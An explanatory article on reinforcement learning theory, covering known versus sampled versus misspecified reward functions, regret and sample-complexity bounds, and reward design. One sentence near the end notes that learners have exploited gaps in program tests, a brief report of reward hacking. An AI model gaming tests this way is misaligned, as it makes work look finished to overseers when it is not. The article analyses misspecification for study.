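# Known, Learned and Misspecified Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning Theory

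## The decision problem and what it means to know its reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (such as a program that steers a robot or plays a board game) can learn to act well over a series of steps, when each action affects the situation it faces next. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. At the start, the agent may not know how the world responds to its actions or which outcomes earn reward. Much of the mathematical theory assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only how the world responds. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, write that the reward function is known in most applications and in many theoretical papers, and that most of a problem's complexity comes from not knowing how the world responds.

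Their remark combines a convention among theorists with a claim about engineering practice, and the two need separate support. The word "known" also covers two questions, whether the agent can compute the function it has to maximise and whether that function is the one its designers want maximised. The answer to the first can be yes when the answer to the second is no, because designers can fully specify a reward function that doesn't match what they want.

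### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

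Maran and colleagues give the example of a water reservoir. The state is the water level and the natural inflow, the action is the amount of water the operator releases, and the aim is to meet daily demand without an overflow. The next level can be calculated from the current level, the inflow and the release. The inflow depends on the weather, and the agent has to learn its pattern from experience.

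A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward along one run, and the value of a policy is its expected return. Where each run lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon, the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r(s_h,a_h)\;\middle|\;\pi,\ s_0=s\right].$$

In the episodic setting, the run, or episode, then ends and a new one begins from a fresh starting state. For tasks with no fixed end, theorists commonly use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount factor two roles: it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$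 as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

To see where the two functions do their work, let $V^\star_h(s)$ be the best expected return obtainable from step $h$ onwards. The best return after taking action $a$ at that step is

$$Q^\star_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\star_{h+1}(s'),$$

and $V^\star_h(s)$ is the largest of these numbers over the available actions. The reward function supplies the payment for the present step, and the transition function weights everything that comes after it. An agent that has both can start at the last step and work backwards, which takes computing time but no experience of the world. Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, call that case planning. Learning starts when something is missing, and in their version a great deal is: the agent begins with nothing but the lists of states and actions.

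### The two-road example

For example, suppose an agent must travel for 10 steps and commits to one of two roads before the first step. On the slow road it receives a reward of 0.8 per step, so its return is always 8. On the fast road it receives 1 per step, but after each step it enters a state called Crash with probability $q$. In Crash the reward is 0, and no action lets the agent leave before the episode ends. A state like this, with low future reward and no exit, is called a trap.

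Counting steps from 0, the agent collects the payment at step $h$ of the fast road only if it has survived $h$ chances of crashing, which happens with probability $(1-q)^h$. The expected return of the fast road is therefore

$$\sum_{h=0}^{9}(1-q)^h=\frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{q}.$$

This comes to 9.56 at $q=0.01$ and 6.51 at $q=0.1$. The two roads are equally good at about $q=0.0507$, and the agent should drive fast when $q$ is below that value and slowly when it is above. The sum has the same form as a discounted return with $\gamma = 1-q$, so the crash risk plays the same role as Murphy's chance that the interaction ends.

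An agent that knows the reward function already has the values 0.8, 1 and 0, so it only has to learn the probability $q$ to determine which road is better. Otherwise, it must also learn the three rewards. If it receives rewards only for the states it visits, it cannot learn the reward in Crash without crashing.

### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists score a learning agent in two main ways. Regret is the reward that the agent loses while it learns, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Over $K$ episodes, with $\pi_k$ the policy that the agent follows in episode $k$ and $s^k$ its starting state,

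$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^\star(s^k)-V^{\pi_k}(s^k)\right).$$

Suppose $q=0.1$ and the agent takes the fast road for its first 20 episodes, then switches permanently to the other road. Each of those 20 episodes adds 1.49 to its expected regret (8 minus 6.51), so the total stops growing at about 30. An agent that kept choosing between the roads by coin toss would add about 0.74 per episode forever. Maran and colleagues call an algorithm "no-regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions: once the number of episodes $K$ is large enough, the expected regret of its algorithm is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore doubles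 the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode.

When there is no reset, the reference for regret must be chosen carefully. Liu and Su study an agent that starts once and runs without interruption, and at each step they compare its reward with the best discounted value obtainable from its current state. If the two-roads problem continued forever, with no new episode to release the agent from Crash, then after a crash the best obtainable value would be 0, the agent would earn 0, and its regret under this definition would stop growing. An agent can therefore have low regret despite an early disaster, because the reference value drops when the agent crashes.

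Sample complexity is the number of observations the agent needs to find, with a stated probability of success, a policy within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the episodic problem that Zamir and colleagues treat, the known lower bound on this number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bound.

The answer also depends on how the agent gets its data. In the episodic setting, it must travel to a state to learn about it. A generative model, which in this literature means a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state and the reward, removes that difficulty. The simplest way to use one, described by Agarwal and colleagues, is to call it $N$ times at every state and action and take the observed frequencies as estimates of $P$. A third possibility is offline data, a fixed record of somebody else's past actions. Its usefulness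 depends on coverage, the extent to which the record includes the states and actions that a policy under consideration would visit. For example, a record of slow-road journeys has no coverage of the fast road.

In the two-road example, a generative model lets the agent sample the fast road without driving it. If $q=0.1$, 400 calls give an estimate of $q$ with a standard error of 0.015. The break-even point of 0.0507 is more than three standard errors away, so the agent will almost always choose correctly. If $q=0.06$, the agent will often choose the wrong road after 400 calls, but the fast road is then worth 7.69, so the mistake loses 0.31 out of 8. The definition tolerates a gap because the cases that are hardest to tell apart are also the ones where a wrong choice loses the least value.

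### The jobs of a reward function

The reward function has served three purposes so far. It states the objective, since the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected sum of $r$. It is the signal the agent learns from. Theorists also use it to score the agent, because both $V^\star$ and $V^{\pi_k}$ in the definition of regret are sums of the same $r$.

Even within a proof, the function an agent plans with can differ from the one used to evaluate it. In the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its visit counts before each episode, then plans with $r$ plus a bonus that is larger for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is deliberately added to encourage exploration, but regret is calculated from $r$ alone.

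Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses this separation as a design method. He observes that in standard practice one function both evaluates the agent and guides its learning. He shows that if the agent is bounded, meaning limited in its ability to maximise expected reward, designers may do better with two functions, a designer reward that evaluates the agent and an agent reward that guides its learning. In his example, the designer of a chess program cares only about winning. A reward for the win arrives once, at the end of a long game, and is hard to learn from. An extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives more frequent feedback. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent reward that leads to the highest expected designer reward.

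What a theorem means by a known reward depends on the role the reward function plays. In regret analysis, the known function is normally both the objective and the measure of performance, and the agent computes any bonus itself. An engineer who says that the reward is known may mean only that someone has written down a training signal.

### Degrees of access

Learners can have different degrees of access to the reward. Zamir and colleagues assume the most access, with a learner that knows the whole reward function from the start and lacks only the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies the bad tail of the regret rather than its average, also assumes the reward is a known deterministic function. Knowing the reward in this sense matters because the agent can evaluate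 it at states and actions it has never visited.

When rewards are sampled, the agent observes them only for the states and actions it visits, perhaps with noise. Liu and Su study this setting, with each reward drawn from a distribution that depends on the state and action. *Eluder dimension* (2026) also studies it, but equivalently minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The policy may depend on costs already observed but not on the cost function itself, and the transitions are also unknown.

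Feedback is coarser still in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025), where the agent sees only an aggregate for the whole episode. One lower bound in the paper uses an environment that returns a single 0 or 1 per episode, with the probability of a 1 equal to the sum of the losses along the path. Part of the analysis assumes that the transitions are known and the losses must be learned, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

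In the most extreme case, the agent receives no reward signal, and the only evidence about the reward is what people do or say they prefer. Sorg names two lines of research on this problem. Preference elicitation studies how to gather a designer's preferences efficiently, and the related field of inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

| Access to the reward | What the agent has on the two roads | Where it appears |
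|---|---|---|
| Known everywhere | The payments 0.8, 1 and 0, before the first episode | Zamir and colleagues; *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* |
| Sampled on visits | The payment for each step it takes; the 0 for Crash only after a crash | Liu and Su; *Eluder dimension* |
| Revealed late or in total | One figure at the end, such as 6 for a fast journey that crashed after six paid steps | *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* |
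| Never observed, but inferable from people | A record of which road human drivers took, or which journey they preferred | Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning, as in Sorg |

Within the first row, some agents can only evaluate the reward function, while others can also read how it is written. *Reward Machines* (2020) starts from the usual practice, in which the reward is a black box that the agent can query for its current situation without seeing the structure the programmer used to write it. The alternative is to give the agent that structure as a small state machine. If the task is to fetch and deliver coffee, the machine gives no reward in its first state and moves to its second when the agent gets the coffee. Delivery earns a reward only in that second state. An agent that can read this specification can see that the task has two stages, and might use that to learn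 faster. A table listing the reward for every state and action would specify the same rewards without showing the reason for them.

### Whether it is the intended function

In any row of the table, the reward may still be the wrong one. Designers write an engineered reward as a formula or program before training, and they estimate a learned reward from data such as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. Either may differ from the intended reward, the function that ranks behaviour as the designers want, even if nobody has written it down. A proxy is a function that the agent optimises in place of the intended reward. It is misspecified if the two rank some relevant policies differently.

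The definition depends on ranking, so a difference in numbers alone does no harm. If the proxy doubles every reward on the two roads, the break-even value of $q$ does not change and the agent makes the same choice. Leaving something out, however, can change the ranking. Sorg describes a designer who builds a self-driving car and, as a first attempt, punishes it for crashing and rewards it for arriving. That function does not address speeding or driving on the shoulder, so the car may drive on the shoulder. This could happen even if the agent had complete access to its reward function, because the designer did not fully understand his own preferences when he wrote it.

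Whether the agent knows its reward function and whether that function expresses what the designers care about are independent questions. A passenger's single rating at the end of a journey may express exactly what the designers care about, even though the agent never sees the formula behind it. The agent on the two roads can know with certainty that the reward for Crash is 0, and that value may still be far too high. Regret does not measure this error, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the same $r$ that the agent maximises. The average performance of a no-regret algorithm with a misspecified reward therefore approaches that of the best policy for the wrong function.

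## Why theorists treat the reward as known

Theorists who treat the reward as known mostly do so because an agent that had to learn it from samples would need little more experience than one that was given it. Omitting this step shortens the proof and barely changes the result. The argument relies on conditions that many problems meet but some important ones don't.

### The reasons theorists give

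In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2009) assume that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. They don't consider this restrictive, because estimating the rewards too would increase the regret bound by only "some constant factor".

Dann and Brunskill (2015) assume known rewards for simplicity in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. They explain in a footnote that earlier work had shown that the complexity of learning transitions "usually dominates" that of learning rewards. They add that their algorithm and bound extend readily to unknown rewards.

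Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, also use a footnote, which gives the number of samples needed to learn an unknown reward. If the reward is free of noise, the agent needs one extra sample for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs. If it is noisy, the agent needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples in total to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. They call both amounts lower-order terms compared with the number of samples needed to learn the transitions.

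These claims differ in strength. A constant factor might be 1.01 or 5, "usually" allows exceptions, and a lower-order term becomes negligible only as some quantity grows. All three papers make their claims in passing, without proof. A short proof shows which quantity has to grow for the term to become negligible.

### From reward error to lost value

Suppose the agent has the correct transition probabilities but has to estimate the rewards, and that every estimate is within $e$ of the truth. Let $\hat V^\pi$ be the value the agent calculates for a policy $\pi$ from its estimates. The error is at most $e$ at the first step, $\gamma e$ at the next and so on, so for every policy

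$$|\hat V^{\pi}-V^{\pi}|\le e+\gamma e+\gamma^2 e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent chooses $\hat\pi$, the policy that looks best under its estimates. Its loss compared with the truly best policy $\pi^\star$ splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}=(V^{\pi^\star}-\hat V^{\pi^\star})+(\hat V^{\pi^\star}-\hat V^{\hat\pi})+(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi})\le\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat V$. Each of the other two is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the agent underrates the best policy and overrates its own choice, each by that amount. For an episode of $H$ steps without discounting, the bound is $2eH$.

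The two-road example comes close to this worst case. Let $q=0.08$, which makes the fast road worth 7.07 and the slow road 8, and let every estimate be off by 0.05. If the agent estimates the fast payment at 1.05, the reward in Crash at 0.05 and the slow payment at 0.75, it values the fast road at 7.57 and the slow road at 7.5. It therefore takes the fast road and loses 0.93 per episode, just under the bound of 1.

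Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$. The loss is therefore at most $2e$ times that maximum, however long the horizon. The bound holds whatever the source of the error, so it covers a badly calibrated sensor as well as random noise, but more data removes only the noise.

### Counting samples

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples the agent needs. If the agent averages $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is more than $e$ from the true mean is at most $2\exp(-2ne^2)$. To have all $SA$ estimates within $e$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to take $n=\ln(2SA/\delta)/(2e^2)$ observations of each. An agent that is willing to lose $\varepsilon$ can afford $e=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/2$, and substituting this gives

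$$n=\frac{2\ln(2SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

observations per pair, which agrees with the footnote of Agarwal, Kakade and Yang up to the logarithm. For the transitions, their main theorem requires a number of order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ per pair, and earlier lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1.

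At $\gamma=0.99$ the highest possible value is 100. To come within 1 of the best policy's value, the agent needs about 10,000 observations per state-action pair to learn the rewards and about 1,000,000 to learn the transitions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning the transitions therefore takes $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100, times as many observations.

The extra factor arises because a single reward varies by at most 1, while the value of the next state can vary by as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$, since a transition affects everything that follows. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the variance. The variance of the whole discounted return is at most about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which averages to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ per step over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Transitions therefore need about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as rewards. The factor would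 be $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if the largest swings in value could happen at every step.

The accuracy $\varepsilon$ cancels in the ratio, so a stricter target increases both sample requirements by the same factor. The reward's share of the samples becomes small only as the horizon grows, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the ratio is only 2. For any fixed horizon the share is constant, which is why Bartlett and Tewari can refer to a constant factor while Agarwal, Kakade and Yang refer to a lower-order term.

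Often the agent doesn't need separate calls to learn the reward. If the simulator returns a reward along with each next state, the million calls used to learn the transitions also yield a million observations of the reward, a hundred times as many as the agent needs.

### The same comparison for regret

An agent that has tried an action $n$ times in some state knows its reward there to within about $1/\sqrt n$. Summed over $N$ visits, these errors come to about $2\sqrt N$. If the agent takes $T$ steps, the sum over all $SA$ state-action pairs is largest when it spreads its visits evenly, which gives about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Not knowing the rewards therefore adds regret of order $\sqrt{SAT}$.

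For the whole problem, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ once $T$ is large enough, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. "Minimax" means the best guarantee any algorithm can offer against the hardest problem of a given size. The minimax rate is $\sqrt H$ times the reward term, or 10 times at $H=100$. This is consistent with the factor of 100 in samples, because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. At $H=10$, as on the two roads, the factor is only about 3, so the reward term is hardly negligible.

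When the transition probabilities also differ from one step of the episode to the next (the stage-dependent case), *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a rate of $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the rewards differ between steps too, the agent has $H$ times as many rewards to learn, so the reward term rises to $\sqrt{HSAT}$ and the ratio is again $\sqrt H$.

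The problems that theorists build to prove lower bounds also show that the difficulty lies in learning the transitions. Bartlett and Tewari start from a two-state Markov decision process in which one state always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the rewarding state, one action makes the agent slightly more likely to stay. They join many copies of this process and put the special action in only one of them. Knowing the reward function in advance would barely help the agent, because one visit to each state reveals all the rewards. It would still have to try every action many times to find the special one.

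### How an optimistic algorithm learns both

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm, UCRL2, that starts without the rewards or the transition probabilities. It keeps averages of what it has observed and puts a confidence interval around each. After $n$ visits to a pair by time $t$, the allowed errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{ for the reward}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{n}}\ \text{ for the transitions},$$

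where the transition error is the sum of the errors in the probabilities of all next states.

UCRL2 then plans as if the most favourable MDP inside these intervals were the real one. It sets every reward to the top of its interval and moves as much probability as the transition interval allows to the next state with the highest value, taking it from the states with the lowest values. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, then recalculates the intervals and the policy. If an action is worse than the optimistic estimate, trying it narrows the intervals and lowers the estimate, so the agent eventually stops choosing it.

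An agent that knows the reward can drop the reward interval and keep the rest of the algorithm. In the regret proof, the reward intervals contribute a term of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, as in the rough calculation above, while the transition intervals contribute one of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another. The transition term is larger by a factor of $D\sqrt S$, which is 100 for a problem with 100 states and a diameter of 10.

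Some of that gap may come from slack in the proof. Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some problem. This is larger than the reward term by a factor of only $\sqrt D$, or about 3 in the same example.

Newer algorithms often replace the intervals with a bonus added to the reward. UCBVI attains the minimax rate, and the version in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* takes the reward function as an input. If rewards are sampled instead, the algorithm can plan with the average observed reward and add a second bonus of about $1/\sqrt n$.

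### Continuous states and actions

These counts depend on the agent returning to the same state many times. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to generalise from nearby ones. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) analyses such systems with a known reward. The next state is an unknown function of the present state and action, plus noise. A statistical model predicts that function, with an error band around the prediction. The paper's algorithm, H-UCRL, gives the planner an imaginary extra control that selects the most favourable next state inside the band. An ordinary planner can then find an optimistic policy, because its problem differs only in having more controls. For Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models that supply such bands,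 the paper proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

They write that their results "easily extend" to unknown reward functions by standard techniques, citing Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019). The natural construction follows UCRL2, with the agent fitting a second model to the rewards it has observed and planning with the top of that model's error band. The agent needs no additional imaginary control for the reward, because a higher reward is always better. The regret bound gains a term that depends on how quickly the reward model's uncertainty falls.

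This extension relies more on smoothness than the original does. Curi and colleagues assume that the reward is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state and action. When the agent knows the reward, this ensures that a small error in a predicted state causes only a small error in reward. An agent that has to learn the reward also needs smoothness to estimate rewards in places it hasn't visited. A crash violates the assumption, because the reward drops from 1 to 0 over a tiny change in position. A smooth model fitted to safe driving could predict a reward near 1 for a position where the car has crashed.

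Knowing the reward function can also help direct exploration, a benefit that the growth rate of regret doesn't capture. In one experiment with H-UCRL, the agent must swing a pendulum upright. It receives no reward for positions short of the goal and is penalized for every action. At the largest penalty, only H-UCRL succeeded. A planner that has the reward function can aim for the upright position before it has ever reached it. An agent that learned the reward from samples would observe only zeros and penalties until its first success, and would have to be optimistic about every unvisited position.

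### Conditions for the argument

The derivation requires, among other properties, that the reward observations be unbiased, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. Suppose $q=0.1$, so that the fast road is worth 6.51, and a faulty sensor records the slow road's payment as 0.6 instead of 0.8. The agent then values the slow road at 6 instead of 8, so it drives fast and loses 1.49 in every episode. Further journeys increase its confidence in the wrong value.

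The noise must also be bounded, or at least light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cite Dann and Brunskill for the usual assumption and show that it fails without this condition. They point to financial prices and network routing times as quantities with heavy tails. They require only that the reward has a finite moment of order $1+\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so its variance may be infinite. The regret of their modified UCRL2 is then at most of order

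$$DS\sqrt{AT}+(SAT)^{1/(1+\alpha)},$$

up to logarithms. The first term comes from the transitions and the second from the rewards. At $\alpha=1$ both grow as $\sqrt T$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the reward term grows as $T^{2/3}$ and eventually overtakes the other, and a lower bound confirms that learning the rewards is then the harder task. It can take a long time to become so. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, the two terms in the formula are equal after about 50 million steps, if one ignores constants and logarithms.

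The ordinary average also becomes unreliable, since one extreme observation can dominate it. Zhuang and Sui replace it with estimators that resist outliers, such as the median of means, where the agent divides its observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages.

*Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) finds the same pattern in linear MDPs, where $d$ features describe each state-action pair. Its lower bound is of order $dHK^{1/(1+\alpha)}+d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for $K$ episodes. At $\alpha=1$ the second term is $\sqrt H$ times the first, the same ratio as in the rough tabular calculation. With heavier tails, the first term overtakes the second as $K$ grows.

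The reward function must stay the same, or past observations are evidence about a function that no longer applies. The agent must also see a reward at every visit to a state. If it receives only a total for each 10-step journey, it has a tenth as many numbers to learn from, and each one adds together the rewards of several states.

Finally, the agent must be able to recover from its errors. The $2e/(1-\gamma)$ bound requires an accurate estimate for every state and action, and outside a simulator the agent has to visit a state to learn its reward. In the example of the two roads, an agent that enters Crash to learn its reward loses at most the rest of one episode. Without resets, it could lose all its future reward. Bartlett and Tewari exclude such problems, pointing out that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best long-run average if the agent may end up where it can't reach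 the rewarding states. The bound of Jaksch and colleagues also guarantees nothing in this situation, because a trap makes the diameter infinite.

### When the reward is all there is to learn

Even when all these conditions hold, the comparison can be reversed, because it assumes that the transitions are unknown and that they matter. In a bandit problem, each episode has one step, in which the agent chooses an action (an "arm") and receives a reward. There is no next state to predict, so an agent that knows the reward function picks the arm with the highest reward. An agent that has to sample the rewards has regret of order $\sqrt{BT}$ with $B$ arms, and Jaksch and colleagues note that this rate appears in both the upper and the lower bounds.

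If the two-road journey lasts only one step, the crash probability no longer affects the return, so an agent that knows the payments of 0.8 and 1 has nothing left to learn. If each payment is instead a random 0 or 1 with that average, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 220 trips on each road are enough to distinguish the two averages with 95 per cent confidence.

The reward can also be the only unknown in longer problems. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies agents that know the transition probabilities and have to learn only the losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. The known lower bound on regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{HSAK}$, or $\sqrt{SAT}$ in steps. This is the same order as the reward term derived above, but here it is the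 whole regret. When the losses come from a fixed distribution, the paper's regret bound shrinks with their variance. If the losses are fixed and noiseless, the agent has little to learn, just as Agarwal, Kakade and Yang need only one sample per state-action pair for a noiseless reward.

Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) study the reverse case in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*. They prove that an agent with unknown transitions incurs regret even when the losses never change. The size of this regret depends on how much the agent's future losses vary across the possible next states. That variance is zero if all possible next states are equally good, or if each action leads to only one possible next state. An agent that knows its world is deterministic can learn each transition in one visit, but may still need thousands of visits to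 average out a noisy reward.

When a language model generates text in a single turn, for example, the transitions are known and deterministic. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. The model doesn't have to learn this rule from experience, but the quality of the finished text may be unknown. One can also treat the whole response as a single action, which makes the task a bandit problem in which the prompt varies between episodes. There are too many possible responses to sample each one, so the learner has to generalise from scored responses.

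If the score comes from a program that the learner can run on any text, such as an arithmetic checker, both the reward and transition functions are available, and the learner only has to search for a good response. If the score comes from a person's judgement, estimating the reward is the entire statistical problem, and the lower-order argument doesn't justify assuming that the reward is known. The argument applies again when the conversation continues or the model uses outside tools, because the next state includes a reply that the model can't predict with certainty.

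## The argument that engineers supply the reward

The lower-order argument fails when visiting a state to learn its reward would do too much harm. The argument that engineers write the reward function and give it to the agent would cover those cases too. The agent wouldn't have to sample the reward, so a self-driving car wouldn't have to crash to learn that crashing is bad.

Parts of this argument appear in published papers, but the full version below is a reconstruction. Maran and colleagues write that the reward is known in most applications. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*, assume a written specification and unknown transition probabilities, and cite safety-critical systems as the reason for wanting guarantees. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing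 Effectiveness*, describe a branch of safe reinforcement learning in which the agent knows in advance exactly which actions cause catastrophe.

1. In safety-critical work, designers write the objective before they deploy the agent.
2. The agent can evaluate a written function at states it has never visited.
3. The written function ranks outcomes as the designers intend.
4. The remaining uncertainty is about how the world responds to the agent's actions.

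Therefore, theorists may assume that the agent knows the reward.

The theorems don't depend on the ranking premise, because regret is measured against the written reward function, whether or not that function is the intended one. Most of the evidence against the argument concerns this premise, so it casts doubt on the theorems' practical value but not on their mathematics.

### Where the argument works best

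Control engineers often want to hold some quantity at a target. For a drone that should hover at 10 metres, an engineer might write

$$r(h,u)=-(h-10)^2-0.1\,u^2,$$

where $h$ is the height and $u$ is the motor effort beyond what hovering needs. The drone can measure both quantities, and it can calculate that being on the ground costs 100 per step without ever hitting the ground. Near the target, the formula expresses what the engineer wants. Further away it doesn't, because a height of 20 metres also costs 100, and that is harmless.

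The engineer can correct this by forbidding heights below 1 metre. In a constrained MDP, the engineer writes a cost function $c$ alongside the reward, which might be 1 in every forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit $d$.

Temporal logic lets an engineer specify a whole course of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the language that Majumdar and colleagues use, adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. "Not Crash until Arrived" is a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach a goal before it enters any bad state. Standard methods translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, much like the reward machine for delivering coffee. Majumdar and colleagues define regret as the gap between the best achievable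 probability of satisfying the formula and the agent's probability, summed over episodes.

On the two-road journey, the slow road satisfies this formula with certainty and the fast road with probability $(1-q)^{10}$, which is 0.90 at $q=0.01$. The slow road therefore ranks higher under the formula however small the crash risk is. Under the original reward function, the fast road scores 9.56 at $q=0.01$ and the slow road scores 8. An engineer who replaces that function with the formula has decided, perhaps without noticing, that no amount of saved time justifies any risk of a crash.

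The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues also needs the smallest non-zero transition probability as an input. Suppose the car drives forever and must never crash. The fast road is safe if $q=0$ but certain to cause a crash eventually if $q$ is any larger, and no finite record of safe driving can distinguish the two cases. Given that $q$ is either 0 or at least 0.01, 500 safe steps are enough, because a road with $q=0.01$ would produce that record less than 1 per cent of the time.

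Programs that check mathematics or code come closest to meeting all the conditions. A proof checker can evaluate any proposed proof, including one that no learner has produced, and the transitions are already known, as in any single-turn text task. The objective can still be wrong. The checker verifies the proof of a formal statement, which may differ from the theorem its author had in mind. Tests for a program cover only some of the possible inputs, and learners have exploited such gaps.

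### When designers write the function

Designers usually do write the objective before deployment, but often after watching agents learn from earlier versions. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

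Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions as code, another program trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the code using feedback on the results. In one run on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight functions, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

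A reward function found by trial and error may work because it suits a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the true score is the number of steps an agent spends without hunger. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the resulting true score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). With one of the functions, the agents' average total score was between 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

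In Sorg's terms, such a function is an agent reward, and the designer reward may exist only in the designer's head.

### Objectives that no reward function expresses

Designers may also know exactly what they want and still be unable to write it as a reward for each state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function of this kind makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

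Their most instructive counterexample has two states and two actions, and can be retold with a delivery robot. The robot passes through two junctions, whatever it does, and keeps to the left or the right at each. The designers accept either side as long as the robot uses the same side at both. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards at the second. The returns then satisfy

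$$(x_L+y_L)+(x_R+y_R)=(x_L+y_R)+(x_R+y_L).$$

The left side is the sum of the two acceptable policies' scores, and the right side is the sum of the two unacceptable policies' scores. These sums are equal whatever numbers the designers choose, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

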